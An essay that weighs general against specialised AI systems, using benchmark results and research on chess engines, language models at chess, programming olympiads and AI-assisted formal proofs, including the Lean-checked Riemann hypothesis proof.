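In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 argument about whether a simple design could produce sudden gains. One laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go theory, simplified its program and ended up with a stronger player, whereas Robin Hanson had expected ability to depend on accumulated knowledge and on components from many specialised firms. Computer Go had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against that speed.

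Hanson replied that computing already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But he added that most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson had been asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He didn't think one more tool was much evidence about that, and suggested looking at how complex the strongest *broad* systems turned out to be.

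Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could replace a great deal of expert knowledge, and AlphaZero soon strengthened the point by doing so in two more games. But he went too far in dismissing the knowledge itself. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered and frequently played all twelve of the chess openings that people play most often. This suggests that much of what human players had learned about openings was sound.

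Hanson was right about how widely the result applied. AlphaZero's training method needs a simulator accurate enough for millions of practice games and a final outcome that nobody disputes. Most jobs can't provide these, but some other fields can, and DeepMind's AlphaProof later reused the method for mathematical proofs.

DeepMind's lead in chess didn't last either. An open-source project, Leela Chess Zero, reproduced the AlphaZero method, and Stockfish's developers replaced their hand-written scoring formula with a neural network while keeping their own style of search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from a list of chess engines as it stood on 19 April 2026. The 208-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 77 per cent against Leela. Stockfish added a neural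 network to decades of chess-specific engineering, and its higher rating looks more like Hanson's picture of shared parts and accumulated detail than like a runaway leader.

### General models at chess

A language model usually plays chess by reading the position as text and writing down a move. Until recently, language models played badly this way. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Ordinary language models won 0.7 per cent of their games on average, and lost most of the rest by breaking the rules or the required format. "Reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, won 45 per cent. OpenAI's o3, on its low-effort setting, was the best of the models they then tested against a chess engine, with a rating of about 758 on a scale based on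 the website chess.com.

Chessdom, a chess news site, gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 after another competition in 2025. That is more than 900 points above Kolasani and colleagues' estimate for a model of the same name. Kolasani and colleagues had given o3 no record of earlier moves and made it request the board through a tool, and the two estimates were based on different opponents. Chess ratings of language models depend heavily on the test setup and the opponents.

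The competition that Chessdom covered was the first in Game Arena, a series run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle. The series' technical report, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), compares leading models as of February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The models got the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and a model forfeited the game after four failed attempts at one move. Most of them also played two-player poker, 20,000 hands per pair.

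| Model | Chess rating (lowest model set to 0) | Poker result (big blinds won per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
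| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |

The models rank very differently in the two columns. The best chess model lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5, near the bottom at chess, made a sizeable profit. The same weights can play both games, but a model's skill at one was a poor predictor of its skill at the other.

The chess results don't seem to come purely from memorised games. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started the games from 20 different common openings, the ranking hardly changed. The models played almost equally well in the opening, but differed more in the middle of the game, where positions are less familiar. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves there, often ones that failed to get their king out of check.

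Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests this more directly with 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move. When the test came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of them. Five human players tried samples of about 20 puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, each got 75 per cent, while the two weakest got 47 and 40 per cent on samples somewhat harder than the full set.

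### Newer models and stronger engines

In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*) tested more recent models against eight chess engines of known strength. They rated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale based on ratings at the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each model played only 32 games, partly because a game with Sol often cost more than $15. The usual error formula gives a margin of very roughly 180 points either side of Sol's rating, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

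Among later models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, with a rating of 1996 after 61 games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks fourteenth, with a rating of 1867 after only 11 games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, is rated 1963. The likely ranges for all three overlap. Astra and Fable are far more capable than the older Gemini at most work, so chess ability hasn't simply risen along with other abilities. One plausible reason is that developers put much more effort into programming and mathematics than into chess.

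Sol's 2071 and Stockfish's 3652 come from different rating pools. The Princeton test allows a fairer comparison, because several of its eight opponents were versions of Stockfish limited in how many positions they could examine per move. Stockfish rated 2085 with a limit of 100 positions, about level with Sol. With a limit of 3,000, it rated 2838, above every language model in the test. The Stockfish that AlphaZero faced in 2017 could examine 3,000 positions in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

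### Small language models trained on chess

Several groups have tried to make small language models good at chess by training them on chess data, and have often cited high scores on chess puzzles as evidence that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested that interpretation by building KinGPT, a tiny model with 25 million parameters (adjustable weights). It was trained only on positions paired with the best move, so it could only name a move.

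KinGPT found the right move in 85 per cent of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times larger and was trained on games, commentary and chess websites, found it in 28 per cent. On a wider range of puzzles, KinGPT scored 70 per cent and C1-4B, a model intended to explain chess to people, scored 54 per cent, though those two scores come from different samples. A high puzzle score is weak evidence of general understanding if a system that can only do puzzles gets the better score. Despite scoring 54 per cent on puzzles, C1-4B lost all 32 of the whole games it played in the Princeton test.

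Small changes had large effects in Tang's experiments. When the models were told how many moves away checkmate was, one general model's rate of legal moves rose from 5.5 to 20 per cent, while another's fell from 19 to 3 per cent. Both had the same number of parameters and, by Tang's account, the same training text. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from complete games instead of puzzles solved only 2 per cent of the checkmate positions. Tang attributes this mainly to the kind of positions it had seen, but the amount of data could explain it just as well, because the puzzle version had about 240 times as many training positions.

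Tang also argues for pairing a general model with a verifier instead of training it on chess. A chess engine checked each answer and returned feedback on what was wrong, and the model had up to ten attempts. One model without chess training went from 1.2 to 21 per cent correct. I expect much of that gain to be luck, because the feedback included a list of the legal moves. In one of Tang's examples the list has 32 moves, and picking a different one at random on each of the nine retries would find a single correct move 28 per cent of the time.

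Dionisopoulos and colleagues found a different kind of fragility in a model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to name the best move immediately, then used reinforcement learning to get it to reason in words. It played well, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. When they trained on sequences of several good moves, the model played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves. For the same amount of training, practising four chess tasks also produced better moves than practising move selection alone. This is a limited form of transfer, since all four tasks were chess.

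### QUEEN: a language model joined to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a system with about 4 billion parameters that joins a small general language model, SmolLM3, to a chess network from the Leela project. The chess network plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, but it can't explain its moves. New connecting layers feed the chess network's internal signals to the language model as it generates text.

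The researchers first froze both existing models and trained the layers connecting them on factual questions, such as which pieces are on a given row or which pieces could capture which after a certain move. They then paid $652 for GPT-5.6 Sol to write explanations of 15,000 positions, discarded the ones that recommended bad moves, and trained the combined model on the rest. After this step, the combined model had a rating of 1782.

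Seven rounds of a loop modelled on AlphaZero followed. In each round:

- The model suggested three moves for each of several hundred thousand positions, and then explained the position that each move led to.
- If all three moves were mistakes, Stockfish replaced the worst with its own choice. If the model went wrong in one of the later positions, the process moved down to that position and started again.
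- Another language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position, without adding anything new.
- Stockfish compared the new analysis with the model's original one, and the researchers discarded it if its moves were worse. The model then trained on what remained.

The rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. It fell by 105 points in the fifth round. If each of these ratings also came from 32 games, chance could easily explain a drop of that size, but not the total rise of 915 points.

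To test how much the narrow expert contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without the chess network and gave it a written list of the pieces instead. It lost all 32 of its games, and its first move was acceptable in 10 per cent of tactical puzzles, compared with 74 per cent for the full model at the same stage. A version that kept the chess network but skipped the drill questions also lost every game. The full model therefore needed both the expert's knowledge and the drill questions that taught it to read that knowledge.

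The 514 Elo figure comes from a comparison the researchers ran before the seven rounds, not on the finished model, so Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) is misleading when it presents the figure as QUEEN's strength without its engine. The figure is also only a nominal rating for a player that never scored a point. Nobody ran the seven rounds without the chess network, so the later 915 points can't be divided neatly between the network and the loop.

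The loop also used narrow systems, since Stockfish supplied missing moves and selected which analyses to keep. QUEEN therefore had a much stronger player correcting its work, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules to learn from. QUEEN also remained weaker than the Leela network, one of its own components. Novaknown gives the network's rating on the Princeton scale as 2987, 290 points above QUEEN's. QUEEN didn't just copy Leela's moves, because it chose differently in 54 per cent of positions with at least five good options, though the choice matters very little in such positions.

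The general model seems to contribute little to the playing strength. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Sol's explanations with text that a program assembled from Stockfish's analysis. That version started at 2115, 333 points higher, and was still 151 points ahead after three rounds, though by then it was improving more slowly.

The language model added the ability to explain moves, but the loop helped much less with this. Sol graded the explanations, including its own, on a five-point scale. QUEEN and Sol both scored 3.51 for considering sensible alternatives, but QUEEN scored 2.76 for correctly describing the ideas in a position, while Sol scored 3.61. Stockfish could reject a bad move in any round, but nothing in the loop checked whether a "fork" mentioned in an explanation was actually on the board.

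## Programming contests: a hand-built pipeline against a more general model

Programming contests suit language models much better than chess does, because code makes up a large part of their training. Each contest problem is new and describes a task in words. The contestant has to find an algorithm and write a program that runs within time and memory limits and passes hidden tests, which serve as the verifier.

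The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, split among subtasks for easier and harder versions of the problem. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a system built for the contest. It later gave the same six problems to a newer model, o3, with almost none of the contest-specific engineering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the two, and people often cite the result as evidence that general models make specialised engineering unnecessary.

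### The o1-ioi pipeline

The engineers started from o1, a general reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. They then built a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model wrote further programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that those inputs obeyed the problem's rules.
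3. The pipeline ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster. Correct programs all agree, whereas wrong ones often fail in different ways.
4. It ranked the candidates using a learned scoring function and their failures on tests. Clusters it had already tried lost points. The engineers had tuned these penalties on earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

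In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, placing in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model was therefore already writing programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline failed to select enough of them.

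OpenAI also simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that gives programmers Elo-style ratings. These results separate the parts of the pipeline:

| System | Simulated CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on code | 1807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

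Specialising o1 for programming contests raised its rating by 541 points. More than half of the gain came from discarding programs that failed the examples given with the problem.

### What o3 did differently

The researchers gave o3 each olympiad problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64. Even a perfect selector choosing from the samples that gave o1-ioi its score of 362.14 would have finished about 33 points behind o3.

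During training, o3 also learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, brute-force program that tried every possibility, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. The brute-force program was too slow to submit but easy to get right. Engineers had built a related kind of checking into o1-ioi's scaffold by hand, whereas o3 had learned to do some of that work itself.

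*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-built strategies. o3 did reach gold without the o1-ioi pipeline, but the results don't show that it did better because it was more general. It had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad also had more recent training data. o3 had also trained on code. It beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench, which tests fixing real software bugs, so its gains extended beyond contests, but only to another kind of programming.

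A fairer test of the pipeline would have run it with o3, but OpenAI reports no such test. If o3 had gained another 60 points that way, the result would have shown that better models and hand-built selection work well together.

### NVIDIA's specialised models

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) returned to specialisation and measured what each stage contributed. They started from two of the company's general models. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, while Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

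The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out its reasoning on them. They then trained both Nemotron models to imitate these worked solutions. They also trained Nano with reinforcement learning, rewarding only programs that earned full credit. They called the resulting models Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

The contest procedure, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the procedure submits ten that differ from one another. The scores and the most useful earlier programs then go into the prompt for the next round. Human contestants also see their subtask scores, so the rules allow this feedback.

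For the general version of the system, the scores on the 2025 olympiad were as follows, against a gold threshold of 438.3:

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After imitating worked solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | Not used |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

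Imitation more than doubled the small model's score but raised that of the large model, Ultra, by only about a tenth. Ultra had less to learn, but it was also trained on far fewer examples. Most of Ultra-CC's gain came from GenCorrect, partly because it allowed 50 attempts per problem instead of one. Ultra-CC would have scored about 505 by submitting 200 independent programs per problem, so GenCorrect achieved roughly the same score with a quarter of the submissions.

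The specialised training still helped when the model was allowed many attempts. The original Ultra scored less than 461 even with 200 attempts, at least 44 points below Ultra-CC.

Reinforcement learning added only 11 points to Nano-CC, which seems low given OpenAI's account of o3. But NVIDIA's run was small, with 2,847 training problems, and it began after the model had already learned to imitate a stronger one. The model was also rewarded only at the end of very long answers, which makes it hard to learn which steps helped.

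For the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues built a separate competition version of Ultra-CC that learned from a stronger general model, GLM 5.2. In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, and chose among them by running them on test inputs the model had written, much as o1-ioi had. The researchers also stored the model's numbers less precisely. This lowered its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points but made it 3.7 times as fast, which left time for many more attempts.

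The competition version scored 535.4 out of 600 in August 2026. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the top contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports Xu's score. The system was the first AI known to have outscored every human on an IOI problem set. The run followed the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, though the organisers did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once, far more computing power than the contestants had.

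After the olympiad, the researchers ran the standard five-round procedure on the same problems five times. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The competition version scored about 14 points above that average, which is well within the spread, so there is little evidence that the last-minute changes to the search helped. The standard procedure would usually have beaten the top human as well.

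This specialised system also relied heavily on general models, both for its starting weights and as teachers. Ultra's single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad rose by 5.2 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher, and by 13.9 points, to 59.4 per cent, with GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 itself scored 66.0 per cent without any of NVIDIA's contest training. Ficek and colleagues give no GenCorrect result for GLM 5.2, so the specialised model may have beaten the top human mainly because it used a better search procedure than its teacher had been given.

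Specialisation had a clearer advantage in model size. On a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad, Nano-CC beat the original Ultra with about one-eighteenth as many active parameters. A developer who needs only one skill and wants low running costs therefore has good reason to choose a small specialised model.

### General models in the 2025 and 2026 contests

In mid-2025, general models were still unreliable on hard contest problems. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, contains 456 problems from olympiads and university contests. The best model in its published tests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 35.5 per cent of them on the first try, and 3.8 per cent of the problems that no human had solved in competition. *LiveOIBench* compared 34 models with human olympiad contestants. The best, GPT-5, beat most of the humans but not the top medallists.

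The AI companies did better in the contests themselves, where they could use unreleased models and many attempts. At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI abandoned the o1-ioi approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the company used several general reasoning models, none of them trained for the IOI. The best of these had just reached gold at the mathematical olympiad. Another model and a simple rule chose the submissions. The system would have placed sixth against 330 humans. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* lists its score as 533.29, compared with 591.23 for the winner and 446.75 for GenCluster, an elaborate selection procedure built around an open-weight model. OpenAI had stronger models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approach either.

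The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams of three get five hours to solve 12 problems, took place a month later. OpenAI's general models solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11 of OpenAI's 12, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad says there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025), although the models could run their code in a sandbox and the experimental model chose which answers to submit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have ranked second among the university teams.

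By July 2026 an OpenAI system could beat the strongest adult competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes an exhibition match at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest series. A model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small scaffold that let it use more computation, solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the human runner-up scored 4,300. The system took hours to solve the hardest problems, and Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said it couldn't have solved most of the set six months earlier.

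The newest models need even less help. The testing company Vals AI runs each model in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and asks for one final program per problem. The model can write and run its own tests, but it has no internet access and never sees an official score. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated on 29 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored full marks on three years of olympiad problems, including the 2026 set, which came out after both models' training.

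### Does the next general model always catch up?

In both cases, general models quickly overtook the specialised system. OpenAI published a higher score for o3 within months of o1-ioi's contest. NVIDIA's system beat every human in August 2026, and less than three months later two general models got full marks on the same problems without the 50 submissions that NVIDIA's system had.

These are only two cases, and neither shows that specialisation had stopped being useful. The later models were stronger for several reasons, and their makers had trained them heavily on programming. Nobody has published a contest-trained version of GPT-6 Astra to compare with the original, and olympiad scores could no longer show an improvement because the original already gets full marks.

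Specialisation may also help developers who don't have the best general model. GLM 5.3, a later version of the teacher model NVIDIA used, averages 68.44 per cent in the Vals AI test, while NVIDIA's system got 89 per cent of the marks at the 2026 olympiad. The results aren't directly comparable, because NVIDIA's system had score feedback and far more attempts, but the gap suggests that a contest-specific system can make up for a weaker model.

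Noam Brown of OpenAI predicted in 2025 that within a year the model alone might outperform any scaffold his team could devise. He seems to have been largely right about scaffolds that choose among thousands of answers. Models still benefit from being able to run code, though, as an informal test in November 2026 illustrates. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes the test, which used a five-day-old CodeForces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved, after nearly 110 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases, though the testers didn't submit them to CodeForces. Astra and Neon could run commands, but the testers had switched off Claude Opus 5.5's tools for its first attempt. After seven and a half minutes,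 it returned no solution, only a command to write a brute-force program and check its guess.

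## Mathematics: from dedicated provers to general models

A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, which is a stricter check than testing a contest program, since tests can miss bugs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, worked entirely in such a language. A year later, general language models did better while writing in ordinary English. By the end of 2026, a general model had helped prove the most famous open problem in mathematics, and people believed the proof mainly because it had been formally checked.

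### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand.

A theorem in Lean starts as a goal, which the user works on with commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The induction tactic replaces this with two smaller goals. One is the case n = 0, where both sides are 0. The other is to show that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, which comes down to n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A tactic for routine algebra proves this equation. Once no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof and accepts or rejects it.

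The kernel is about as narrow as a system can be. It can't suggest a tactic or distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. It also checks a proof only against the theorem as written, so if someone mistranslates a question into Lean, a valid proof may be a proof of the wrong statement.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. According to Lean's website, it has nearly two million lines.

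### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, each worth seven points, to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024, DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems.

AlphaProof, described by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), handled the problems outside geometry. It applies AlphaZero's loop to Lean: a network suggests tactics, a search tries them out, and the successful proofs become training data. Unlike a move in a board game, a tactic can split a goal into several, and the search then has to prove all of them. The network also estimates how many more tactics a proof will need, whereas AlphaZero estimated who would win.

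AlphaZero could play any number of games from the same starting position, but a prover needs a supply of different problems. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

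AlphaProof also kept training while it attempted the hardest olympiad problems, so DeepMind in effect trained a new specialist for each one. A language model wrote large numbers of variants of each problem, such as special cases and generalisations, for AlphaProof to practise on.

AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model based on Gemini, Google's general model, with a program that uses the rules of geometry to derive everything that follows from a diagram. When the program could not complete a proof, the model suggested an extra point or line. The system used its own formal language because Lean is awkward for this kind of geometry.

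AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, so the two systems scored a combined 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than the students, since people translated the problems into formal language by hand and the system took up to three days on a problem. The learning algorithm and the language models that supplied practice problems were general, but the provers themselves could only prove theorems.

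### Gold in ordinary language

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a language model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit, without translation or a proof checker. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, exactly the gold-medal threshold.

OpenAI described its entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. The same model did very well at the informatics olympiad soon afterwards, which is fairly good evidence of generality. Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, was partly specialised. DeepMind had given it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, and some general advice on approaching olympiad questions.

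Doing without Lean meant relying on people to mark the answers. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

The rise from 28 to 35 points doesn't measure how much generality helped, because the problems were different and the newer models benefited from another year's research and computing power. Dedicated systems had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combined a search for Lean proofs with reasoning in words, also solved five of the six 2025 problems. Lean's project timeline lists Aristotle's public release in October 2025. The general models, however, needed neither human translators nor days of extra training for each problem.

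General models later took over translation too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September 2026 Claude translated a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1, it is the sum

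$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and a standard construction extends it to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly ½. This limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a simple estimate.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that a member of staff told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros in question satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

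On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, which is 17 million lines long, more than eight times the length of Mathlib.

#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov wanted to show that a certain set of points could not be too large. The trick is to build a polynomial that is zero at all of them, several times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then

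$$mN \le D$$

A polynomial of degree 100 whose zeros are each repeated five times can be zero at no more than 20 points. More repeats lower the limit. But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would have the same effect as one more repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand lifts if $X$ is a million.

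From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits he has little command of some of the mathematics the proof used.

The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a related idea that OpenAI published that day, so a rival's result helped Anthropic almost immediately. Robin Hanson had expected AI projects to benefit from one another in this way.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the human guide's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is less sure how to divide the credit between Alpöge's skill with AI systems and his access to better models and more computing power, and guesses that both played a part. The August attempt gives some support to *Quanta*'s view, since a bare instruction had not been enough. But Claude may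 have improved by November, and Alpöge may have used far more computation.

Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the version of Claude used for the proof as one of Anthropic's unreleased models. Claude is a general model, but it is unclear whether this version had extra training in mathematics or what scaffold it ran in. The proof is therefore evidence of what a general model can do with an expert guide and a perfect checker. It is unclear whether a customer could have got the same result from the Claude then on sale.

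#### How outsiders checked it

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The volunteers had to establish four things.

The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, people had settled this before the proof existed. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and other experts had since examined the statement in Mathlib. In ordinary notation it reads

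$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The condition $s \ne 1$ shows the care this takes. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns every function a value at every input, so the statement excludes that point.

The code also had to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Finally, several independently written checkers went through the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

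Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the release contained 175,187 files and that a single independent checker found no errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. Rubinstein also confirmed that the code proves the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Without Lean, mathematicians would probably have taken a long time to accept the proof. One expert told *Quanta* that the formal version was the only reason to take it seriously, because Alpöge's outline in words made no sense to specialists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians, by contrast, are still working through a 900-page draft on the same problem that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

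Mathematicians could be certain the proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the guide's 22 November version still reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the original, which passed the same kinds of check. The first proof was evidently far longer than necessary, and the verifier gave nobody a reason to shorten it because it only accepts or rejects proofs.

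### OpenAI's results and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI had started the run of famous results in May 2026, when one of its language models disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, says OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results together. Williams puts the number at 706, while Häggström counts 722 manuscripts.

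The Yang–Mills proof followed on 26 October. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI's computer-checked proof does this for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter. The result, discussed in Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

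Lean could settle less here than in the Riemann case. It could confirm that the conclusion followed, but physicists and mathematicians still had to decide whether the formal statement captured what they mean when they say the theory exists. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

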